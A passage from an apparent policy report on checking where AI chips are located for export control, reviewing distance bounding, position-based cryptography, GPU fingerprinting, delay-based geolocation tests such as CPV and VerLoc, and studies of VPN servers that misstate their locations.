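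Singapore is a harder case. A 1-millisecond reply, as in the Johor example, excludes China, but it places the chip only within 100 kilometres of the landmark at fibre speed, or 150 at vacuum speed. If the landmark is in Singapore's city centre, central Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is about 22 kilometres away and Batam Centre, in Indonesia, is about 28, so the chip could be in any of the three countries.

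A reply would have to arrive within about 0.15 milliseconds to rule out central Johor Bahru. But Tuas, an industrial district at the western end of Singapore, is about 24 kilometres from the city centre, slightly farther than Johor Bahru. Any circle around the central landmark that includes Tuas therefore also includes Johor Bahru, however accurate the clock. To distinguish chips in Tuas from chips in Johor Bahru, an operator would need landmarks elsewhere on the island.

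### How close a border can be

The table gives the longest round-trip time that rules out a place at a given distance from the landmark, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and processing takes no time. The last column shows how far from the landmark an honest chip could be and still pass if it replied instantly over perfectly straight ordinary fibre.

| Landmark and place to exclude | Distance | Longest round trip | Farthest honest chip |
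|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur and mainland China | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 1,330 km |
| Kuala Lumpur and Singapore | 300 km | 2.0 ms | 200 km |
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.67 ms | 67 km |
| Seoul and North Korea | 40 km | 0.27 ms | 27 km |
| A landmark 5 km from a border | 5 km | 0.033 ms | 3.3 km |

In the last case the whole exchange has to finish within 33 microseconds (millionths of a second). Even if the landmark is in the same building as the chip, so that travel takes almost no time, a fast server processor needs tens of microseconds to produce a common type of digital signature. A small security processor can need several milliseconds. The challenge also has to pass through network equipment and a general-purpose processor. In IAPS's design, the general-purpose processor communicates with the landmark and passes on messages signed by the AI chip, because most AI chips cannot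 run the whole protocol themselves. An ordinary signed reply would therefore probably miss the limit, and a 1-millisecond signature would take about thirty times as long as the limit allows.

Brands and Chaum's approach keeps the slow cryptography out of the timed exchange. The device first commits to a string of secret bits, so it cannot change them later. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time. The device combines each with one of its secret bits, using a very simple operation, and replies immediately. The verifier times only these exchanges. At the end, the device reveals its commitment and signs the record of everything sent. A distant device could meet the time limit only by guessing each answer before the challenge arrived. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so the chance of passing k rounds is 1 in 2^k, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

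Rasmussen and Čapkun note that receiving and decoding a radio signal and preparing the reply adds about 170 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 25 metres. They built a device that reflects the challenge without decoding it and responds in under 1 nanosecond, so a dishonest device could appear at most about 15 centimetres closer than it was. Physics therefore allows very tight bounds, but such methods need special hardware and a direct link, whereas advocates of chip location checks hope to use a firmware update and the public internet.

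### The same signals with a different owner

Precise enough timing measurements could in principle show which side of a border a chip is on, because a chip 5 kilometres to the north would produce different timings. Ownership has no effect on the timings, so better equipment would not reveal who owns the chip.

Two situations can be physically identical and still differ in who owns a chip. Suppose that in both, the chip sits in the same rack in Johor, runs the same programs and responds to each landmark at the same instant. In the first, a Malaysian company owns the server, and in the second, that company sold it yesterday to a buyer that has left it in place. Because the landmarks receive identical signals, any procedure an official uses to interpret them must give the same result in both situations. If that result is a single owner, it is wrong in at least one of them.

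This argument does not depend on how precise the measurement is. Even if the landmarks located the chip to the nearest millimetre, the signals would be equally likely under either owner, so the official would have no reason to revise any earlier belief about who owns it.

The argument also covers the company at the top of the ownership chain and the identity of a tenant who rents the chip. It applies less directly to the purpose of the computing, because a busy chip might respond more slowly than an idle one, so a change of workload could conceivably affect the timing. But two workloads can load a chip in the same way and have different legal purposes, as with the recommender systems that the November 2026 rule exempts. And where a heavier workload did slow the reply, network congestion or a deliberate delay could produce the same reading.

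A sale can change the timings that the landmarks record, for example if the new owner switches internet providers or moves the servers. IAPS suggests watching for such shifts, but notes that ordinary changes in a data centre's connections can also cause them. A shift in timing is therefore a reason to ask the owner what happened. The official still needs a contract or a company register to learn who the new owner is.

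Location can support a conclusion about ownership when combined with records. If a chip can only be in one particular building, and a reliable register shows that one company owns all the hardware there, the official has good evidence of who owns the chip. The register connects the building to the company, so if it is out of date, a more accurate distance measurement will not correct it.

### What exactly is within the circle

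Strictly, the bound applies to whatever holds the secret key, although the argument so far has assumed that the reply comes from the chip. In *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, Hancke and Kuhn describe distance bounding as establishing that the partner "holding that secret" is within a certain radius.

If the key exists only inside one chip and the chip signs each fresh challenge, the chip must be within the radius. The challenge has to reach the key and the signature has to come back, so any number of relays in between can only add time. This is the main reason the method works well for excluding distant countries.

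If someone has copied the key, the bound applies to the device using the copy, and the original chip can be anywhere. Combining measurements from several landmarks also becomes unreliable, because the feasible region assumes that one device answered all of them. If two copies in different places answer different landmarks, each disc contains the copy that answered, but the overlap may contain neither.

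How hard it is to extract a key depends on the hardware. AI Frontiers reports that removing the key from an Nvidia chip would take highly specialised tools, but that this might not deter a motivated opponent. To address this risk, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a GPU be identified by small physical peculiarities instead of a stored key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

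Alpay and Alpay use a similar fingerprint, based on tiny differences in how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. It stayed stable for six hours under full load, and a program could tell two GPUs apart every time. But the two were different models, so the result does not show that the fingerprint can separate two chips of the same model. They rely on earlier research for that. In their location test, the landmarks timed replies from an open network port, while a program on the GPU measured the fingerprint separately. Hashing the two records together shows that nobody altered them afterwards, but it does not prove that the machine that answered the landmarks contained the GPU.

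Brands and Chaum's rapid exchange makes a related compromise for speed by having the device send simple bits and sign them later. If the key holder shares those bits with an accomplice nearer the landmark, the original protocol does not guarantee that the key is close. Cryptographers call this attack "terrorist fraud". A chip version would therefore need hardware that kept the bits as secret as the key.

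### Proving presence with no key at all

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that, under the usual assumptions, a device cannot establish its position without holding a secret.

In their model, several verifiers surround a claimed position and coordinate over a private channel. They can send any messages at any time and measure exactly when the replies arrive. Several cheating devices, none of them at the claimed position, can also communicate secretly with one another. The theorem is that for every protocol, some group of cheating devices can make the verifiers see exactly what they would have seen from an honest device at that position. The group needs no more members than there are verifiers.

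The result holds even if the cheats have only ordinary computers and the verifiers have unlimited computing power, so a harder cryptographic puzzle does not help. Chandran and colleagues also found that earlier schemes relying on hidden or moving verifiers fail in common settings where the device learns whether it has passed.

Whether the theorem rules out location checks on chips depends on its assumptions. It concerns a device with no credential except its position, and it allows cheaters to use cloned devices. Chandran and colleagues point out that giving each device tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, with a secret inside, avoids the problem. An AI chip with a well-protected key is meant to be such a device. The theorem does not apply to it unless someone can copy the key, in which case more landmarks or better clocks will not restore the lost protection.

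ERCIM News' *Position based quantum cryptography* describes another assumption, that colluding opponents control all the space that honest participants do not occupy. A real smuggler controls much less, so a check can be useful against particular opponents even though no protocol is secure against all of them. The check's operator then has to say what those opponents cannot do.

Chandran and colleagues found that one such limit, on how much data the cheats can store, makes secure positioning possible. The verifiers broadcast more random data than the cheats can store as it passes, so a device at the right place can compute an answer that the cheats cannot. Four verifiers are enough to check a position in three dimensions. In a later paper, *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues called this setting "relatively hard to justify in practice".

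### Quantum versions

The 2009 attack works only if cheats can both keep a message and pass it on. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so researchers hoped that quantum messages would prevent the attack.

Buhrman and colleagues showed that the hope was only partly justified. Cheats who share unlimited entangled particles (particles whose measurement results are linked even at a distance) can defeat every position-verification scheme, including quantum ones. Secure schemes do exist if the cheats share none. In the simplest one, cheats pass a single round with a probability of at most about 0.89, so they would pass 100 rounds in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts, provided they began each round without entanglement.

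In practice, security therefore depends on how much entanglement an attack needs. The attack by Buhrman and colleagues needs a doubly exponential amount, which later work reduced to exponential. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) concludes that the general attacks still need far too much entanglement to be practical.

Fan-Yuan and colleagues have since carried out a complete experiment. Two verifiers about 2 kilometres apart each sent half of a 40-bit message to a device between them, and one of them also sent a very faint pulse of polarised light. The device used the message to look up how to measure the pulse, measured it and returned the result to both verifiers. The verifiers repeated this two million times a second and confirmed the device's position to within 75 metres. The security argument is that an attacker would need a number of entangled pairs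 that grows with the length of the message.

That is far more precise than a check over the internet, but the experiment used very different equipment: dedicated fibre, superconducting light detectors and a custom circuit that looked up each answer in about 117 nanoseconds. Loss of light also limits the range. Fan-Yuan and colleagues state that earlier protocols could tolerate a total loss of only 3 decibels, or half the light. Even the very clear fibre in their experiment would lose that much in about 21 kilometres, before counting losses in the detectors. Kon, Primaatmaja and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-basis Quantum Position Verification Secure against Generalized Adversaries*, are working on protocols that cope better with loss and imperfect equipment.

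A quantum check of this kind would verify that a device at a certain place had answered. Because position is the only credential, any machine with the right equipment could have answered, and an official would still need a key or a fingerprint to identify the chip.

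## Controlled tests of location by network delay

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested delay-based location on machines whose positions they already knew. In the better tests, the typical error is around 60 kilometres, which is small enough to tell Malaysia from China but too large to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. Most of the machines were in Europe or North America and were not set up to disguise their location, and very few were AI chips.

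### Early work on internet hosts

In 2004 Gueye and colleagues published constraint-based geolocation, the method of overlapping circles. Earlier methods could only return the position of a landmark, usually the one whose delays most resembled the target's. The new method could return any point on the map, and used the middle of the overlap as its estimate. The size of the overlap also roughly indicated how uncertain the estimate was.

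In *Towards IP Geolocation Using Delay and Topology Measurements* (2006), Katz-Bassett and colleagues found that the error of such methods depended mostly on how far the target was from the nearest landmark, and that combining circles from several landmarks did little to change that. Their own method, topology-based geolocation, also used the route that messages take, which they traced with traceroute, a standard tool that lists the routers along the way and the delay to each. They calculated the positions of the routers and the target together, choosing the arrangement that best fitted all the delays. They also used hints such as place names in the routers' labels, after checking that these were consistent with the delays.

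The new method had a median error of 67 kilometres on a set of university computers, compared with 228 kilometres for the best earlier method. Universities are convenient test sites because their addresses are public and their connections are good, but this also makes their computers easier to locate than most machines.

According to Kohls and Diaz, later methods with trusted landmarks could sometimes narrow a location to a street. But a dishonest target can bias the delay estimates, and most of the early tests did not include one.

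### Client Presence Verification

Client Presence Verification (CPV) tests a claimed location instead of searching for an unknown one. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *CPV* (2015), designed it for websites that restrict films, gambling or voting to certain regions. A user claims to be somewhere, and the website picks three servers, called verifiers, that form a triangle around that place. The verifiers then test whether the user's computer is inside the triangle:

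1. Each verifier in turn sends the computer a signed note of the current time. The computer forwards it to all three verifiers, and each records when the note arrives.
2. The verifiers now know the total delay from any one of them, through the computer, to any other. For each pair of verifiers they keep the total for the faster direction.
3. From the three remaining totals they calculate the delay between the computer and each verifier. If the totals are 20, 22 and 24 milliseconds, the delays are 9, 11 and 13.
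4. They treat these delays, and the delays among themselves, as the lengths of lines, and use areas to judge whether the computer is inside the triangle.
5. They repeat the measurement, up to 600 times in the tests, and accept the claim if a large enough share of the rounds passes.

Internet delays often differ by direction, so the faster direction is a better guide to distance. Between two verifiers about 950 kilometres apart, the median delay was 30 milliseconds one way and 16 milliseconds the other.

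Lines from the computer to the three verifiers create three triangles. If the computer is inside the triangle formed by the verifiers, the areas of these three add up to the area of that triangle, and if it is outside, they add up to more. Suppose the verifiers are all 10 milliseconds apart, so their triangle has an area of about 43 square milliseconds. A computer in the centre also gives a total of about 43, while one 5 milliseconds beyond the middle of a side gives about 93. Real delays are noisy, so the verifiers allow some excess. They also fail any round in which the computer seems farther from a verifier than the other verifiers are, or in which the delays could not form a triangle.

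The verifiers never convert the delays into kilometres, so congestion that slows a whole region has little effect on the answer.

Abdou and colleagues tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that belonged to PlanetLab, a research network. They formed 34 triangles of computers, ranging from about the size of Maryland to about the size of Spain. For each triangle, every other computer reported its location as the triangle's centre. This produced 146 cases in which the computer was inside the triangle and 2,301 in which it was outside.

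CPV wrongly rejected 12 to 13% of the computers inside the triangles and wrongly accepted 7 to 9% of those outside. Many of the mistakes involved computers near the sides. When Abdou and colleagues left out the inside computers that were less than a tenth of a side's length from that side, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. For the computers farther from the sides, 10 to 20 rounds were enough.

False claims were also easier to catch when they were farther from the computer's true location. CPV rejected 97% of claims that were off by more than 200 kilometres. Together with the overall rate of wrong acceptances, this implies that roughly a quarter of the nearer false claims succeeded, even though these computers did nothing to disguise their delays.

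Even these rates are probably optimistic, because Abdou and colleagues chose each triangle's tolerance and pass mark to suit the same computers they reported results for. Each triangle had only about four computers inside it, so settings that suited those computers might not suit another one.

CPV can show that a computer is in a particular country only if the triangle of verifiers lies within that country, or if several triangles overlap only there. The smallest triangle in the tests covered about 32,000 square kilometres, more than 40 times the area of Singapore. A data centre on the Johor Bahru waterfront would also be difficult to verify, because there is almost no Malaysian land to the south of it for a verifier, and any triangle wholly on land would leave it close to a side.

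### VerLoc

CPV depends on three verifiers that the website trusts. VerLoc, which Kohls and Diaz published in 2021, has none. It is meant for networks such as Nym, which passes messages through servers in several countries to hide who is communicating with whom. Nobody is in charge of all the servers, so they have to check one another's locations.

Each server announces its location. A shared random number determines which other servers will measure it, so no operator can choose servers that would favor its claim. In the simulations, each server had at least 80 of these partners. The two servers in a pair time each other by sending 200 messages each way, and both publish their shortest round-trip time.

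A program converts the published times into distances using a curve of typical internet speeds. Kohls and Diaz built this curve from 1.8 million measurements between 16 servers at known locations and 6,042 relays of Tor, another anonymity network. The program guesses the server's position, compares the distances from that position to the server's partners with the distances estimated from the times, and adjusts the guess until the mismatch is as small as possible.

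The program checks the country by drawing circles with radii calculated from the delays and the speed of light in fibre, then finding where they overlap. It scores each point in the overlap by how well it fits the delays, adds up the scores in each country and picks the country with the highest total. Each server also gets a confidence score, which is the share of its measurements that imply a plausible speed. The program treats any result with a confidence score below 0.2 as unreliable.

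Kohls and Diaz first tried this on 1,000 simulated servers in 15 European countries. The median error was 103 kilometres, and the program picked the right country 92% of the time. It had the most trouble with small countries. For servers in the Netherlands, it picked Belgium 21% of the time, and for servers in Slovakia, it picked Hungary 18% of the time. Sites at the edge of the map were also hard to place because most of their partners lay in one direction. This problem was associated with 95% of the failed checks in Spain but 20% of those in Romania, which is more central.

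A further simulation tested VerLoc against servers that lied about their locations and timings. VerLoc accepted no false location until 30% of all servers were lying, when it accepted three. It wrongly rejected honest servers sooner, 23 of them when 20% of servers were lying and 105 when 30% were.

The live test used 943 European servers in the Nym network. The median error was 60 kilometres, but the mean was 178, so some estimates must have been far off. About a third of the servers fell below the confidence threshold, and their median error was 256 kilometres, compared with 55 for the rest.

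Some of these errors may come from the reference locations rather than from VerLoc. Kohls and Diaz took each server's true position to be the centre of the city its operator had entered, so if an operator named the wrong city, an accurate estimate would have been counted as an error. The 92% figure for countries comes only from the simulation, where the true positions were certain but the delays were artificial.

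### Best guesses and upper bounds

A median error of 60 kilometres describes the accuracy of a best guess, whereas the speed of light gives a landmark a strict upper bound on the target's distance. Abdou and colleagues cite 4/9 of the speed of light in a vacuum as a typical speed for internet traffic, after allowing for detours and waiting. If a round trip takes 3 milliseconds, the target is about 200 kilometres away at that speed. The upper bound is 300 kilometres at the speed of light in fibre and 450 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum.

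The 200-kilometre figure is more useful for finding the machine. But the machine could easily be 250 kilometres away if its connection is unusually direct, so the figure cannot be used to rule out that it is across a border at that distance. An upper bound has no typical error of this kind, because it is true whenever its assumptions are.

In its design memo for a chip location system, IAPS cites VerLoc for accuracy within a 100-kilometre radius and calls this adequate for determining whether chips remain in permitted countries. However, 100 kilometres is not the maximum error. In VerLoc's live test, half of the servers were more than 60 kilometres from their estimated positions, and the mean error shows that some were much farther away. IAPS also reports similar precision from a 2024 test by Sheng and colleagues, who used 450 landmarks in the United States. It recommends testing accuracy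 in the countries concerned before anyone relies on the system.

CPV accepts or rejects a location claim rather than producing an estimate or a bound. An official would judge it by how often it is wrong in each direction, because accepting a false claim could hide a smuggled chip and rejecting a true one could send investigators to an innocent company.

### Tests on AI chips

Much less testing has involved AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a "rudimentary" prototype of the timing check for Nvidia's H100. They do not name the developers, say what the prototype timed or give a figure for its precision. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not that the check could tell which side of a border the chip is on. Nvidia has since developed its own delay-based location software.

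Alpay and Alpay published more detail about their 2026 tests on rented GPUs. The table compares the run in which their landmarks could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik with two later runs. The vacuum figures are 1.5 times the fibre figures Alpay and Alpay used.

| Run | Landmarks used | Smallest circle, fibre speed | Smallest circle, vacuum speed | Reported distance from claimed site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
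| GPU in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 4,752 km | None reported |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | 447 km | Within 270 km |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | 118 km | Within 44 km |

The V100 and B200 runs used almost the same number of landmarks, but the B200's result was much tighter because one of its landmarks was much closer. Twenty years earlier, Katz-Bassett and colleagues had found the same dependence on the nearest landmark. The B200's 44 kilometres is better than their median of 67 kilometres, but it comes from a single machine.

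Alpay and Alpay compared their results with the site the provider advertised and did not visit the data centre. The agreement makes the provider's claim more credible, but it is weaker evidence than a test on a machine they had installed themselves. The false locations were also far away; the nearest to Sofia was Reykjavik. A false location in a neighbouring country would have been a better test of what export officials need.

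### Identifying the chip

Tee and Happel's proposed fingerprint would replace the secret key as proof of which chip is responding. They point out that, according to an Nvidia white paper, the system protecting this key is not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

Their method makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to read a shared counter and add one to it. Each processor records the number it read, which shows its place in the order. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order, so the same race produces a different pattern on each GPU. A number called a seed sets some random delays and selects which part of each processor takes part, so changing the seed changes the pattern.

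The manufacturer or regulator would run the program with many seeds before a chip is sold and store the results. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds without warning and compare the chip's answer with the stored results. Using a new seed each time prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and two as later checks. The closest stored pattern belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two checks, the figure was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5 to 100%.

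In this experiment, a program identified which of 24 GPUs was responding, but it did not measure the distance to any of them. Every GPU in the test had a stored record, so the program only had to pick the closest match. A real check would have to distinguish far more chips and recognize when a chip had no stored record, which means deciding how close a match must be. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to find out whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes over a chip's lifetime.

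Combining the fingerprint with a distance measurement is hard because each run of the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds. If the run time varied by just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the distance would be 2,900 kilometres at fibre speed, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to mainland China. To keep the uncertainty to 100 kilometres, the landmark's operator would have to know the run time to within about 0.03%. Tee and Happel recognise that an inconsistent run time could hide a change of location. Timing a short message separately would avoid the problem, but then something else would have to prove that the message and the fingerprint came from the same machine.

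### Errors and borders

According to IAPS's memo, export enforcement needs precision of "tens to low hundreds of kilometers", which the best results achieve. Excluding a distant country requires less precision. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur could exclude mainland China even with a circle as large as the V100's.

Many of the borders that matter to export officials involve much shorter distances. Central Johor Bahru is about 22 kilometres from central Singapore, half the distance that Alpay and Alpay reported for the B200. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from North Korea, less than VerLoc's median error.

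Closer landmarks would help near borders. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, estimate that a full-scale landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, so operators could probably afford some extra coverage where it is most useful. No controlled test has shown how well such a network would distinguish between chips on opposite sides of the Johor Strait.

If officials used a method with CPV's best error rates to check 1,000 honest data centres, they would wrongly flag about 20. Chips in the same building share its internet connection, so one bad route could make thousands of them look suspicious at once. IAPS therefore suggests repeating the measurements over hours or days and investigating only if the suspicious readings persist. This filters out delays caused by temporary congestion, but it does not help if a data centre's normal route is long.

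These results may also not hold in other regions. CPV was tested in North America and VerLoc in Europe, where networks are dense and landmarks are plentiful. IAPS warns that where networks are less developed, internet providers may send domestic traffic through another country and back, which makes nearby machines look distant. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the accuracy achievable in and around export-controlled countries as an open research question.

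The machines in these tests were also easy to reach. The PlanetLab computers existed for network experiments, the Nym servers ran VerLoc as part of their normal software, and Alpay and Alpay's B200 had an open port that would answer a landmark. A commercial data centre usually has a firewall that blocks unexpected messages, so its owner would have to let the landmarks' messages through. An owner with something to hide might refuse or set up the connection in a way no experimenter had tried. Researchers have come closer to those conditions by measuring commercial proxy servers, whose operators may gain customers by advertising locations where they have no machines.

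## Measurements of VPN and proxy servers in use

A proxy server passes messages between a customer and the rest of the internet, so a website receives the proxy's IP address instead of the customer's. A virtual private network (VPN) does the same over an encrypted connection. People use VPNs for privacy, to get around censorship or to watch programmes available only in certain countries. VPN companies compete partly on how many countries they offer.

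VPN companies sometimes advertise servers in countries where they have none. *As Advertised?* (Tkacik, 2018) describes how Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed the problem while studying censorship through a VPN server advertised as being in Saudi Arabia. The notice that Saudi Arabia shows in place of gambling websites never appeared, because the server was in Germany. Weinberg thinks the usual motive is cost, since it is cheaper to keep many servers in one place than one server in each of many places. Placing servers elsewhere also lets a company avoid doing business in difficult countries.

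Some VPN companies disclose that their servers are outside the country their addresses indicate. In 2022 India introduced a law requiring VPN companies to store information about their users for at least five years. ExpressVPN (2022) responded by removing its servers from India, but it continued to offer Indian addresses from machines in Singapore and the UK, under labels such as "India (via Singapore)".

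### What address databases are worth

A website usually looks up a visitor's country in a commercial database of internet addresses. The companies that compile these databases use registration records, place names in router labels, and geofeeds (files in which the holder of a block of addresses states where it uses them). Much of this information comes from the companies whose locations are in question.

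Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, found more than 5,000 geofeeds in November 2026, covering 1.6 million address blocks. Publishers can sign these files cryptographically, but none had, and a signature would prove only who wrote the file. About 281,000 blocks appeared in more than one geofeed, and some 1,200 of them were listed in different countries, including one listed in Sydney in one file and in Singapore in another. Such conflicts are rare, but comparing geofeeds cannot expose an operator that declares the same wrong country in all of them.

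*WHEREIS* (2026) tested three databases on address blocks in use outside the world region where their holders had registered them. The databases placed between 7% and 92% of these blocks outside the region of registration, depending on the database and the region. The low scores suggest that some databases still rely on registration records. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four databases across 175 countries and found failure rates of 53 to 61% in Asia and 9 to 20% in Europe.

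IPinfo sells a location database that may be much more accurate than others, but the evidence comes from its own employees. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) tested six databases on public servers that network companies provide for troubleshooting. For IPv4 addresses, the older and more common type, IPinfo's database gave the right country 96% of the time, compared with 56 to 65% for the other five. However, Leung and Gasser had first removed any server whose advertised location contradicted IPinfo's own timing measurements. IPinfo uses the same kind of measurements to build its database, so this step probably helped its score.

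### Timing 2,269 servers

Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) ran the largest independent test of VPN locations, reported in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*. They measured 2,269 servers belonging to seven services, which together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. One service advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City.

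The researchers took their landmarks from RIPE Atlas, mainly its "anchors", which are well-connected machines with accurately recorded positions. There were about 250 anchors by the end of the study. Timing every server from every anchor would have been slow, so the researchers worked in two stages. They first used three anchors on each continent to find out which continent a server was on, then randomly picked 25 more landmarks on that continent, including some of RIPE Atlas's smaller devices.

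About 90% of the servers ignored pings, so the landmarks could not time them directly. Weinberg and colleagues instead contacted each landmark through the VPN server, from a computer in Frankfurt. The resulting time, B, includes the round trip between Frankfurt and the server as well as the one between the server and the landmark. To estimate the Frankfurt part, the computer also contacted itself through the server. That message covers the route between Frankfurt and the server twice in each direction, and takes a time C. The round trip between the server and the landmark is then approximately

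A = B − 0.49C

The factor of 0.49 comes from servers that could be timed both ways. If B is 50 milliseconds and C is 40, A is about 30.4 milliseconds, which allows a distance of 3,040 kilometres at fibre speed. But if the Frankfurt part took 1 millisecond less than the formula assumes, that distance is 100 kilometres too short, so the correction turns a strict upper limit into an estimate.

### Why the simplest method did best

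Weinberg and colleagues compared four ways of estimating a computer's location from network delays. They tested the methods on 190 computers around the world whose owners had reported the machines' locations.

Constraint-based geolocation, the oldest and simplest of the four methods, uses only a maximum distance for each delay. Its estimated area contained the computer's true location in 90% of cases. A version of Octant also assumes a minimum distance, so it draws rings instead of discs, and its estimated areas missed about half of the computers. Spotter, which uses the average distance for each delay and the spread around it, did worst, with half of its estimates more than 10,000 kilometres off. A hybrid of Octant and Spotter also missed about half of the computers.

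The likely reason is congestion, which makes nearby computers look distant. A method that assumes a minimum distance can therefore exclude a computer's true location. Constraint-based geolocation drew larger areas than the other methods, so it was less precise but more often right.

The method sizes each landmark's disc using a maximum speed estimated from that landmark's past measurements, rather than a physical limit. For one landmark this speed was 93.5 kilometres per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre. Some discs were therefore too small, so Weinberg and colleagues set a minimum for these speeds and discarded any disc that was inconsistent with the larger discs drawn at full fibre speed. The improved method covered the true location of every test computer, but these were the same computers that had exposed the original errors, so it might have missed some in a new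 group.

### The results and the undecided servers

The table shows the verdicts on the VPN servers.

| Verdict | Where the estimated area lay | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | Entirely in the advertised country | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | Partly in the advertised country | 642 | 28% |
| False | Entirely outside the advertised country | 638 | 28% |

The paper's abstract rounds this to a third of servers definitely outside the advertised country and another third possibly outside it. Of the 638 servers with false claims, 401 were on a different continent from the one advertised. False claims mostly involved countries where few VPN companies offer servers. The ten most commonly claimed countries accounted for 84% of the credible claims but 11% of the false ones. The misplaced servers tended to be in countries with cheap and reliable hosting, such as Germany, the Netherlands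 and the United States. All seven services declined to explain the results.

The address databases mostly matched the locations that VPN companies advertised. For one service, timing supported at most 61% of the advertised locations, counting every uncertain case in the company's favour, while five databases matched between 91 and 99%. For another service, two of the five databases matched about as small a share of the advertised locations as timing supported. Weinberg and colleagues suspect that VPN companies influenced the databases, but say they have no hard evidence.

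For the uncertain servers, the delays could rule out distant locations but could not confirm the advertised one. If the estimated area covers parts of Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, for example, the server is not in North Korea but could be in any of those three countries, so a company that advertised it in Belgium may be telling the truth. At least 462 of the 642 uncertain servers were on the advertised continent.

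Weinberg and colleagues used other records, such as lists of known data centres, to resolve 353 of the 995 servers that timing alone had left undecided. For example, one estimated area covered parts of both Chile and Argentina, but the only data centres in it were in Chile. This approach settled 55% of cases where the area spanned more than one continent, but only 23% of those where it covered several countries on the same continent.

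A group of 20 servers near the US-Canada border shows how unreliable the estimated areas could be at this scale. The servers shared an operator, a network and a block of addresses, so they were almost certainly in the same data centre. Yet no point lay in all 20 areas, so if the servers were in one data centre, at least one area did not include it.

### Stricter and faster checks

Some of the same researchers ran ICLab, a project that measured censorship through VPN servers and needed to know which country each server was in. *ICLab* (Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) describes a check that calculates how fast a message would have had to travel to reach the nearest edge of the advertised country and return in the measured time. The project rejects the server if that speed is more than 153 kilometres per millisecond. The check does not estimate where the server is.

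The VPN services that ICLab used advertised servers in 216 countries, but at least one server passed the location check in only 55. The check's speed limit is about a quarter below the speed of light in fibre, so it could wrongly reject a server with a very direct connection. Niaki and colleagues accepted this risk because they did not want to blame the wrong country for censorship. They could stop using a doubtful server, but an export official who wrongly rejects a data centre's stated location makes a false accusation against a company.

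The check can also be too lenient. It assumes that each message went only as far as the nearest border, so a server just across that border would usually pass. For the 55 countries, the check therefore only failed to disprove the claims, and Niaki and colleagues' word "confirmed" is too strong.

Measuring one of the larger VPN services in the 2018 study took a full day. In 2024, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues looked for a smaller set of landmarks that would give the same verdicts, in *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*. They applied ICLab's check to 559 VPN servers, using all 780 anchors that RIPE Atlas then had. Fourteen anchors chosen at random reproduced 90% of the verdicts, but the best method needed 280 to reproduce all of them. That method picked the first 100 at random and then added anchors that were on different networks and far from those already chosen.

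They measured success by agreement with the full set of anchors, which may itself have been wrong about some servers. Using fewer landmarks can lead to accepting a claim that the full set would reject, but never to rejecting a claim that the full set would accept. Checking chips with fewer landmarks would therefore save money at the risk of missing some diverted chips, but it would not put additional honest owners under suspicion.

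### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that the practice is still common. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, updated in April 2026, examined about 150,000 addresses from 20 VPN services. It found that 17 of the services had traffic leaving from a different country than the one advertised. The other three, Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe, had no mismatches. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, who wrote the article, all work for IPinfo, and the article promotes the company's data.

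Five services offered a location in the Bahamas, and all five served it from the United States. Four of the example servers answered a machine in Miami within 0.42 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel at most 63 kilometres each way in that time, and the nearest Bahamian island, Bimini, is about 80 kilometres from Miami. With a landmark this close, timing can exclude even a neighbouring country. Two services advertised servers in Mogadishu, Somalia, that were actually in Nice and London.

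These individual measurements are more persuasive than the article's ranking of VPN companies. The ranking's 53% figure for NordVPN, for example, includes both countries that the company served from elsewhere and countries that IPinfo could not measure, so it is not a rate of false claims.

In a smaller university study, *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) found fewer problems. In spring 2025 they checked 221 addresses from four VPN services, covering 14 countries in Europe and the Americas. They rejected 24 because IPinfo's database placed them outside the advertised country, and another 24 because the servers did not answer a device in the same city within 1 millisecond. A slow reply cannot show that a server is outside the advertised country, although the paper later describes the rejected servers that way. The study therefore gives good reason to exclude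 the 48 servers from research, but does not establish that 22% of the advertised locations were false.

A wrong location can also be an honest mistake. Leung and Gasser timed troubleshooting servers from 18 companies or listing sites, and 9 of the 18 had at least one server that could not have been in its stated location. One site listed a server in London that the hosting company advertised as being in Sydney. An official who found a similar contradiction for a chip would have reason to ask questions, but could not yet conclude that anyone had lied.

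### From proxies to rented chips

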